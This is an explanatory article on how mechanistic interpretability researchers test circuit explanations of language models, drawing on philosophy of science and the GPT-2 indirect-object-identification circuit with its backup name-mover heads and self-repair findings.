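# How interpretability researchers respond when a mechanistic account makes a wrong prediction

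## Circuit explanations and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. A training procedure produces these computations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights, so the finished network comes with no account of how it works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. In their definition, someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. By that standard, a wrong prediction counts directly against an explanation, and researchers must then improve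 either the way they break up the network or their hypotheses about what the parts do.

The approach took shape around the time of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which argued that meaningful algorithms lie in the connections between a network's neurons. Its examples came from image recognition. Most later work concerns language models, and nearly all of these are transformers.

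### Transformers and circuits

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. For each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then passes through a series of layers, each containing attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each head and MLP reads the stream, computes a result and adds it back. So the stream at any depth equals the starting encoding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

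An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to a later one. It separately calculates how much weight to give each earlier position and what to copy from the positions it weights heavily. An MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each.

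Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one and leave the others in place. But later parts of the model then receive an altered residual stream and may behave differently.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, researchers claim, produces a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads, which they said together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Other circuits consist of single neurons, or of features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the first.

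### Mattering and having a role

A circuit diagram usually implies that each component matters, meaning that the behaviour changes if someone interferes with it, and that it plays a named role, such as copying a name. Papers often treat these as one claim, but evidence that a component matters is only weak evidence for its role. For example, cutting a radio's power cable silences it, but the cable doesn't select the station.

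Wang and colleagues tested the importance of heads and their roles separately. They first searched for heads whose removal from a pathway changed the output, then ran experiments on what those heads do. They thoroughly tested the role of the "name mover" heads, which they said copy a name to the output. For two other groups of heads, they wrote that they had left out some checks on the weights for lack of time, so the evidence for those heads' importance is stronger than the evidence for their role. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the field's methods, also scores the two kinds of claim separately. One track tests whether a method finds the components that matter for a task, and another tests whether it finds the internal value that stands for a given variable.

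A role can also belong to a group of heads that each matter little on their own. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models of three to four billion parameters label a sentence after a few examples in the prompt, using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". On their account, about twenty "writer" heads record the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it. "Reader" heads later match the new sentence against those records and copy the right label, while "brake" heads push against whichever label came last. No single writer carries more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together carry between 64% and 92%. Knocking out six named writers had no more effect than knocking out six random heads from the same layers.

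An account that names both parts and roles yields several kinds of prediction:

- What removing a part does. If the brake heads really push against the latest label, the model should favour that label once they are gone. Gao and Gao found this, and found that the removal nearly tripled the model's preference for the correct label.
- What the circuit does alone. With everything outside it disabled, the circuit should still produce the behaviour.
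- What happens on new inputs. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how much attention the readers pay to matching labels, using prompts with twelve examples. It correctly predicted prompts with one example per label in two of the models, and failed on longer prompts.
- What the weights should look like. If a head copies names, the part of its weights that determines what it copies should turn a name into a higher score for that same name. Wang and colleagues calculated this directly. For the three name movers the name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
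- What editing a part achieves. If certain weights store a fact, changing them should change the fact and little else. Barez and colleagues warn that control does not follow automatically even from a mechanism that has passed causal tests.

A circuit can do well on one of these and badly on another. Only some of them bear on roles at all.

### Ablation and patching on two heads

Suppose a model completes "Anna and Ben sat down. Ben spoke to" with "Anna". The proposed circuit has two attention heads. Head 1, in an early layer, finds the name that occurs twice and records it in the residual stream. Head 2, in a later layer, reads that record, attends to the other name and copies it to the output. The intact model gives "Anna" a logit of 9.0 and "Ben" a logit of 5.0. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, is 4.0.

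Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this measure because it cancels out anything that raises both names' scores equally, and because contributions to it roughly add up. They also warn that damage that makes the model worse at everything can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like an improvement.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. To ablate head 1, the researcher runs the model on many prompts of the same shape with three unrelated names ("Carl and Dora sat down. Emma spoke to") and averages the head's output over them. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, using that average in place of head 1's output. The later layers compute from the altered stream as usual. The logit difference might fall from 4.0 to 1.5.

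Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. Zero ablation is simpler because it replaces the output with zeros, but later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on one other prompt.

The fall to 1.5 shows that head 1 matters, but not that it records *which* name occurs twice. Head 1 may register only that *some* name has occurred twice and so switch head 2 on, while another part of the model supplies the name to avoid. Both accounts predict the fall, because the reference prompts contain no repeated name and the average therefore lacks both kinds of information. The second account is plausible because Gao and Gao found a signal of this kind, which registers whether any label has occurred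 twice and lets the readers work.

Activation patching can separate the two. It copies an internal value from one run of a model into another, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, presents it as two prompts and three runs. In the invented case they go like this:

1. Run the model on "Anna and Ben sat down. Anna spoke to", where the right answer is "Ben", and save the output of head 1.
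2. Run it on the original prompt and note the logit difference of "Anna" over "Ben", which is 4.0.
3. Run the original prompt again with the saved output pasted in at head 1.

If head 1 records which name occurs twice, the patch makes head 2 avoid "Anna" and copy "Ben", and the logit difference becomes negative, perhaps −3.0. If head 1 signals only that there is a repeat, the patch changes almost nothing, since both prompts contain one.

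Even a clean result of −3.0 doesn't show whether head 1 records the repeated name itself or its position. A different source prompt can distinguish the two: "Ben and Anna sat down. Ben spoke to". The repeated name is still Ben, but he now comes first. If head 1 records the name, the answer would stay the same. If it records the position, head 2 would avoid the first name in the original prompt, Anna, and the answer would flip. Wang and colleagues ran experiments of this type on GPT-2 small and found both signals, with the position signal stronger.

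Each patch tests only the difference between its two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Pasting values from a prompt without the behaviour into a run that has it tests whether a part is necessary, while pasting the other way tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different answers. Restoring one head changes nothing when two heads must both be right for the output to be right, and breaking one changes nothing when either is enough. In both cases, patching a working part of the circuit leaves the output unchanged, so an unchanged output does not establish that the information is elsewhere, contrary to what *PatchLens* states.

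### Scoring a circuit

A whole circuit is usually scored on faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, running alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Suppose the researcher keeps heads 1 and 2 of the invented model and ablates everything else, and the logit difference is then 3.0, against 4.0 for the intact model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the ratio of the two, which here is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75.

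The plain ratio gives the circuit credit for anything the ablated model would have managed without it. Suppose that ablating every component, heads 1 and 2 included, still leaves a logit difference of 0.5, because the inserted averages happen to lean towards "Anna". Mueller and colleagues subtract this "empty circuit" from both numbers:

(3.0 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71

On this scale, a circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit and 1 if it matches the full model. The correction is small here because the empty circuit scores so low. If the empty circuit had scored 2.0, the plain ratio would still be 0.75, but the normalised score would drop to 0.50. Wang and colleagues reported the difference between model and circuit instead of a ratio. GPT-2 small scored 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so they also described the circuit as achieving 87% of the model's performance.

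A companion score measures how much of the model's performance remains when the circuit is removed and the rest is kept. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this completeness, with 0 as the perfect value. If the invented model still reaches 1.2 without its two heads, the score is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.20, so components outside the circuit account for some of the performance. Wang and colleagues used the same word for a harder test, in which the circuit and the model must still behave alike after any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both. The newer formula covers only the case where that subset is the whole circuit.

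Researchers have not agreed on a pass mark for either number, so there is no standard for judging whether 0.71 is good. This is partly because they use the score for different purposes. Mueller and colleagues, who describe circuit metrics as "largely not standardized", point out that some researchers use faithfulness to find the parts that help a model do well, while others use it to find every part with an effect, including harmful ones. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower performance can score above 1, which is a success for the first purpose but an error for the second. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the second kind of measure for explaining a model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

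Scores are also hard to compare between circuits of different sizes, because adding components usually raises the score and the whole model scores a perfect 1. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. The score also depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 name circuit matches the model poorly on many individual prompts but well on average across the whole set, because the overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

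Published scores therefore vary widely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit that handles temporarily ambiguous sentences, and 0.23 and 0.07 for two circuits in a larger model. The paper interprets only the 0.07 as a sign that many more parts are needed. Barez and colleagues say the typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and concede that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding.

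Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to replace judgement with statistical tests. In the strict version, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed all three, and the GPT-2 name circuit failed all three. Yet Shi and colleagues concluded that the four were far from random selections of parts.

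A researcher whose circuit scores 0.3, or whose patch leaves the output unchanged, can add missing heads, restrict the account to fewer prompts, object to the ablation, or abandon the account. Any of these may be right in a given case. People who had no part in the research have the most need to know how researchers responded to the failed prediction, and whether the revised account led to a new prediction that could fail. A developer who edits a model based on a circuit diagram, or an auditor who uses one to clear a model for release, must be able to tell whether the diagram passed tests it could have failed, or whether researchers adjusted it after each failure until no result could count against it.

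## What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a researcher holds that head 1 of the invented two-head model is the only component that records which name occurs twice. Ablating head 1 should then lower the logit difference from 4.0 to about 0.5, the level that remains when every component is ablated. The measured value is 1.5. The account may be wrong, but the researcher also assumed that the average inserted in place of head 1's output carried no trace of the repeated name, that no later component made up for the loss, that the prompts were typical, and that the code ablated the right component. If any of these assumptions is false, the account could be correct and the result could still be 1.5.

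### Hypotheses and auxiliaries

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, argued that every test in physics has this structure. A hypothesis H implies nothing observable by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary hypotheses A, which cover the instruments, the surrounding conditions and any other theory that the calculation uses. The reasoning after a failure runs:

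1. If H and A are both true, the result will be O.
2. The result is not O.
3. So H and A are not both true.

Logically, a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Duhem's own example, Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton's followers had calculated that if light consisted of particles, it would travel faster in water than in air. The wave theory predicted the opposite, and Foucault's result favoured it. Duhem objected that the result refuted only the particle calculation's assumptions as a whole, and that physicists who cared enough could have built a different particle theory to fit it.

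The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all knowledge. He argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that if necessary they can dismiss an observation as a hallucination. He did not recommend this, and he thought people usually make the smallest change that removes the conflict, giving up their least central beliefs first. A researcher who did the same would adjust an ablation before giving up a published circuit.

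When a prediction fails, keeping the theory and changing another assumption is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as two episodes in astronomy show. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun also shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, and in 1859 Le Verrier attributed the shift to an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never confirmed it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, eventually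 explained the shift.

An auxiliary assumption was wrong for Uranus and the main theory was wrong for Mercury, but Le Verrier reasoned equally well in both cases. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal because astronomers could look for it, and a reasonable response to an anomaly can still turn out to be false.

Some sociologists of science have concluded from Duhem and Quine that interests and allegiances decide which belief scientists give up when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan replied that they had moved from a weak claim to a much stronger one. Logic alone leaves several revisions open, but the evidence may still favour one of them.

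### How far a failure should shift belief

Probability theory can show how to divide the blame between H and A. Suppose the researcher gives the account of head 1 (H) a probability of 0.8 and the assumptions about the test (A) a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the prediction cannot fail. In every other case, it fails with probability 0.5.

| Case | Probability before the test | Probability of the failed result | Product |
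|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| H false, A true | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| H false, A false | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.26. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of H is the share of that total in which H is true, 0.16 / 0.26, or 0.62. The new probability of A is 0.06 / 0.26, or 0.23. The failure has greatly reduced confidence in the test but only slightly reduced confidence in the account.

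If the researcher instead starts with 0.95 for A and everything else stays the same, the probability of H falls from 0.8 to 0.17, while that of A falls only to 0.79. A failed prediction therefore counts heavily against an explanation only if researchers already had good reason to trust the test.

In this example, repeating the doubtful test and getting another failure would leave the probability of H unchanged, because a second failure is equally likely in each of the three surviving cases. If a second test that relies on different assumptions, also trusted at 0.6, fails too, the probability of H drops to 0.39. Checking the original test helps most. If it passes a control experiment that a sound test is about thirteen times as likely to pass as an unsound one, the probability of H falls from 0.62 to 0.17, the same as if the researcher had trusted the test from the start.

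These numbers depend on the assumption that a false account fails the test only half the time. If a false account would fail a sound test 90% of the time, the probability of H after the first failure would be 0.52 instead of 0.62.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects to settling Duhem's problem in this way because the result depends on what each scientist believed beforehand (*Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, 1996). A researcher who is fond of a circuit can start with a low probability for A and keep believing in the circuit after every failed prediction. Mayo wants scientists to test the auxiliaries one by one, and to count a result as evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false.

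The severity of a test matters when an account passes it as well as when it fails. The two-head circuit scored 0.71 on faithfulness. If most random pairs of heads in the model also scored about 0.7, the circuit would probably have scored that high even if the account were false, so the result would be almost no evidence for the account. If random pairs scored near 0, a score of 0.71 would show that these two heads matter, but not what roles they play.

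### Ad hoc and progressive revisions

Researchers who are right to blame an auxiliary assumption still have to replace it. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, judged the new assumption by its effect on testability. In *Science* (1957), a lecture, he conceded that a theory's admirers can always save it from refutation by adding an assumption afterwards, but held that doing so lowers its scientific status. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he accepted the assumption of an eighth planet because astronomers could calculate where to look for it. He rejected Marxists' excuses for the survival of capitalism. Defenders might blame counter-revolutionaries without specifying which actions had made the difference or what to expect next. Such assumptions are ad hoc because they yield no new prediction that could fail.

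Popper listed four ways of evading refutation in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, and doubting the theorist's competence. He proposed a rule against each. An added hypothesis must make the theory rule out more than before. Changing a definition creates a new theory, which scientists must test again. Anyone who rejects a repeatable experiment needs a counter-experiment. A promise that someone will one day derive the right result is not a valid defense.

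He did allow one excuse: a scientist may dismiss a measurement as an error if nobody can repeat it. Interpretability researchers can seldom use this excuse. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make falsifiability part of their definition of the field. They point out that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly reproducible. The remaining doubts are mostly about what an intervention means, for instance whether an average really is uninformative.

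Popper's example of an ad hoc hypothesis shows how easily a critic can misapply the label. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz explained the failure by supposing that moving objects contract. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. After Adolf Grünbaum pointed out the mistake, Popper acknowledged it in a footnote and said only that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity. Ad hocness therefore comes in degrees, and a critic who alleges it should check whether the revised theory makes an untested prediction.

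Under these rules, scientists should still give up a theory once a trusted and repeatable result contradicts it. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, replied that they rarely do. During long periods he called normal science, they treat an anomaly as a puzzle and blame a failure to solve it on the scientist rather than the theory. He observed that if every misfit justified rejection, scientists would have to reject all theories at all times. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein gave them an alternative.

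Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, wanted a standard that would let scientists keep a theory after a failed prediction, but not in every case. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he judged a series of theories instead of a single one. When a prediction fails, supporters of a research programme keep its "hard core" of claims and revise the surrounding belt of auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one did not and at least some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise.

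In an example Lakatos invented, astronomers explain a planet's odd orbit by proposing a small unseen planet. When telescopes don't find it, they propose that a dust cloud hides it and send a satellite to detect the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, they blame its instruments. Lakatos called even this sequence progressive, so long as every step adds a testable prediction and one is occasionally confirmed.

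The hard core of mechanistic interpretability is arguably the belief that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this a conjecture that the field needs to succeed. Accounts of individual circuits belong to the protective belt, so researchers can reject any number of them and keep the conjecture. Defending the field as a whole therefore doesn't show that a particular account is correct.

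Lakatos at first counted a prediction as new only if it concerned an unknown fact. This gave Einstein no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before. His co-author Elie Zahar proposed also counting a known fact if the theory was not designed to explain it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). Under this rule, a researcher who adds a third head to a circuit to account for the unexplained 1.0 of logit difference earns no credit for explaining it. The larger circuit would earn credit if it also explained an old result on other prompts, as long as the researcher did not use that result to choose the head.

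The main objection to Lakatos is that progress may be visible only in hindsight. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as 1. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades trying to purify them, until Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the idea was baseless. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school established that one element can contain atoms of different weights, which chemical methods cannot separate. Chlorine is such a mixture, so Prout's followers had been right to blame the samples, though they had not guessed the reason.

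One of Lakatos's own judgements did not hold up either. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, classed the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment as degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large IQ gains between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of the hereditarian one.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and chief critic, posed a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If they may continue with them, the standard rules nothing out. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and asked only that supporters admit how their programme stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma as unsolved. But a dated appraisal is enough to judge a published response to a failed prediction. Anyone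 can check whether a revised account of a circuit has so far yielded a new prediction and whether that prediction held, without forecasting how the account will fare later.

### Losing content to save a claim

Lakatos had earlier studied how mathematicians protect a theorem. His dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* concerns Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it has twice as many of each, and gives 4. The dialogue's characters meet such counterexamples in several ways:

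- **Monster-barring** redefines "polyhedron" so that the awkward solid is not one.
- **Exception-barring** admits the counterexample and restricts the theorem to solids believed to be safe.
- **Monster-adjustment** reinterprets the counterexample until it fits. One star-shaped solid with twelve five-pointed faces gives −6, but anyone who counts each point of each star as a separate triangular face gets 2.
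- **Lemma-incorporation** finds the step of the proof that the counterexample violates and turns it into a condition of the theorem.

The last is usually the best, because it shows why the theorem fails where it does. But restricting a theorem removes some of its content. Excluding all solids with tunnels rules out the picture frame, which breaks the formula, but also a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which obeys the formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). Restricted far enough, the theorem becomes the empty statement that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds. An account of a circuit restricted to the prompts on which it works would be just as empty. Lakatos wrote that the equivalent in physics would be to declare all bodies Newtonian "except for seventeen anomalous ones".

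### Faults in a mechanism

Researchers can't use any of these standards to decide which part of an account to suspect. Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology, addressed that problem in *Theory Change in Science* (1991) by comparing resolving an anomaly to repairing a device. The researcher first confirms that the fault is real, then goes through the stages of the mechanism to find one whose failure would produce exactly this deviation.

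One of her examples comes from early genetics. Mendel's theory predicted that crosses between yellow mice would produce three yellow offspring for every one of another colour, but breeders got about two to one. The fault could have been in how parents pass on the colour, in fertilisation, or in the growth of the embryo. It was in the embryo's growth, because embryos that inherit the yellow factor from both parents die before birth. These deaths remove one of every three expected yellow mice, which explains the two-to-one ratio. They should also make litters from such crosses smaller, and breeders found that they did.

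Activation patching allows a similar search inside a network. In the two-head model, the researcher can check whether head 2 still avoids the repeated name after head 1 is ablated. If it does, the information must be reaching head 2 by another route; otherwise, some other component must be favouring "Anna" without head 2.

A repaired account can match every output and still describe the wrong mechanism. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes a how-possibly explanation, which describes parts that could produce a behaviour, from a how-actually explanation, which describes the parts that do produce it. His best-known example is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published for the nerve impulse in 1952. The equations reproduced the impulse's shape accurately, but neither man had evidence of how the cell membrane lets charged particles through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi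 make a similar distinction between explanations that match a network's outputs and explanations that also match its internal steps. Adding heads to a circuit until its score rises can still produce only a how-possibly explanation unless someone tests what the added heads do.

### Six responses to an anomaly

Researchers who change or defend a mechanistic account after a failed prediction have six main options. Each can be legitimate or evasive.

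| Response | What researchers do | Legitimate if | Evasive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair by addition | Keep the account and add a component, connection or role | The larger account makes a new prediction beyond the anomaly, and someone tests it | They pick the new part because it closes the gap, and test nothing else about it |
| Narrowing of scope | Keep the account for fewer inputs, models or behaviours | The mechanism gives a reason for the boundary, and the boundary holds on fresh cases | They exclude only the cases that failed, or go on making the broad claim elsewhere |
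| Redescription | Keep the parts but change the claim about what they do | The new description rules out results that the old one allowed | The new description is vaguer, and would have fitted either result |
| Blaming the test | Keep the account and reject an auxiliary hypothesis, such as the choice of ablation, score or prompts | Separate evidence shows the fault, and a corrected test could still refute the account | They object to a method only when its results are unwelcome |
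| Replacement | Adopt a different account | It covers what the old account got right, explains the anomaly and predicts something more | It fits only known results, or restates the old account under a new name |
| Withdrawal | Give up the account with no successor | A trusted test failed, and they specify which claims they give up | They quietly stop making the claim, so that others continue to rely on it |

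The researcher who measured 1.5 could propose that a third head also records the repeated name. Ablating it together with head 1 should then bring the logit difference to 0.5. If the researcher found the third head by searching for a head that had this effect, the prediction could hardly fail. Patching is a better test because the search did not guarantee its result. Replacing the third head's output on the original prompt with its output on a prompt that repeats "Anna" should push the answer towards "Ben".

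The researcher could also revise the account to say that head 1 signals only that some name occurs twice, a claim that the earlier patching test could refute. Saying that head 1 is "involved in tracking names" would not help, because that description fits either outcome of the test and explains neither.

A researcher who blames the test has to specify what was wrong with it. If the inserted average contained some information about the repeated name, using new reference prompts without that information should lower the value to 0.5. If the value stays at 1.5, the researcher can look for another fault, as Lakatos's astronomers did, but each failed excuse reduces support for the account.

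Narrowing an account looks bad by Popper's rule, because a theory that covers fewer cases rules out less. The exception is when the new boundary leads to a prediction of its own. Suppose the researcher claims that head 1 can detect a repeated name only if the two occurrences are within ten words of each other. The circuit should then fail on longer gaps, including in prompts nobody has tried, and a success there would count against the revised account.

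Lakatos held that scientists should not discard a theory until they have a better one, which would usually make it premature to withdraw a mechanistic account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably did not apply this rule to badly degenerating programmes. The rule suits a broad theory that still makes many good predictions more than it suits a diagram of one behaviour in one model. If a trusted test has refuted the diagram's central claim, people who planned to use the diagram to edit the model are better off without it.

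A single paper can combine several of these responses, and each should be judged separately. Researchers can also report an anomaly and leave it unexplained, as astronomers did with Mercury's orbit. This is reasonable while the account still predicts well elsewhere, as long as they keep listing the anomaly as a problem whenever they use the account.

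## Removing the name-copying heads from GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues published an account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence, and also reported an experiment of their own that contradicted the simplest version of that account. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right completion of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is the indirect object, "Mary", not the subject, "John". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts.

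### The circuit

Six types of attention head carry out the three proposed steps (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) or work against them:

| Type of head | Number | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "and", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
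| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use the previous-token record to find "and", which also reveals where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", read these signals from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

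The evidence for the S-inhibition heads is fairly detailed because Wang and colleagues patched these heads to separate the position signal from the name signal. The resulting logit differences roughly fit the formula 2.31P + 0.99N, where P is +1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and N is defined the same way for the name signal. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

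The researchers had not tested any explanation of what the negative name movers do. They guessed that these heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### Knocking out the name movers

Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. If only these three copy the name to the output, removing them should destroy the behaviour. The S-inhibition heads would still mark which name to avoid, but nothing would use that information, and the logit difference of 3.56 should fall to about zero.

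Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once to check that they had not missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that write directly to the output, with the name movers removed. Several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. The negative heads pushed less hard against "Mary", and one of them, head 10.7, now pushed for it.

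The researchers added eight of the newly important heads to the circuit as "backup name movers", bringing the total to 26. In the revised account, these heads take over moving the name when the name movers fail. The researchers suggested that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

Two 2026 papers reproduced the anomaly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the same three heads on their own set of prompts, and the logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. *Mechanistic Tomography* reproduced the backup effect with both mean and zero ablation, so the effect does not depend on which of the two is used.

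### Whether the repair was ad hoc

Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads for closing the gap. They kept every head outside the other groups whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, and called the choice arbitrary. When they then examined the heads, only four behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subject of the clause.

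The 26-head circuit matched the model's normal performance less closely than a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, and the larger one came within 0.46. The larger circuit did better on the harder completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and compares the results. It passed when the removed heads were random or all of one type. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, and the smaller circuit did about equally badly on that search. Adding the backup and negative heads therefore fixed the original failure and some similar ones, but left large failures elsewhere.

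A comment on the forum post *some lessons learned from studying indirect object* praised the researchers for repeatedly finding a subtle flaw in a hypothesis and patching it, and gave the backup heads as an example. Such a patch deserves praise only if it makes predictions that could prove false, and this one made two. If dropout causes compensation, models trained without dropout should not compensate. And if the eight heads really are backups for the name movers, they should respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Nobody had tested either prediction in 2022, so adding the backup heads to the account was candid but still largely ad hoc.

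### Compensation in other models and other text

The dropout explanation failed first. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with values from other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with the total effect of ablating it, which includes how later layers respond. Where ablation lowers the logit by less than the direct effect, later layers have compensated, which researchers call self-repair.

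When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally push down the top answer pushed less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect on each prompt predicted 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2. Because the study removed whole layers, it could not identify which heads respond or what they respond to. The only cause it proposed was a conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness.

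McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a role for the negative heads that explains part of the compensation. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects that the model is about to repeat a word from the text, attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit, which helps the right answer, "war". To measure how much of the head this explains, they replaced it with a stripped-down version that could do nothing but suppress copies. They compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change from ablating the head's output:

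share explained = 1 − (change with the stripped-down head / change with the head ablated) = 76.9%

In the IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so the negative heads suppress it. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, and the logit of "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation by later heads to the two negative heads. This change to the original account was progressive because it replaced a guess about hedging with a role that held on ordinary text and explained part of the anomaly.

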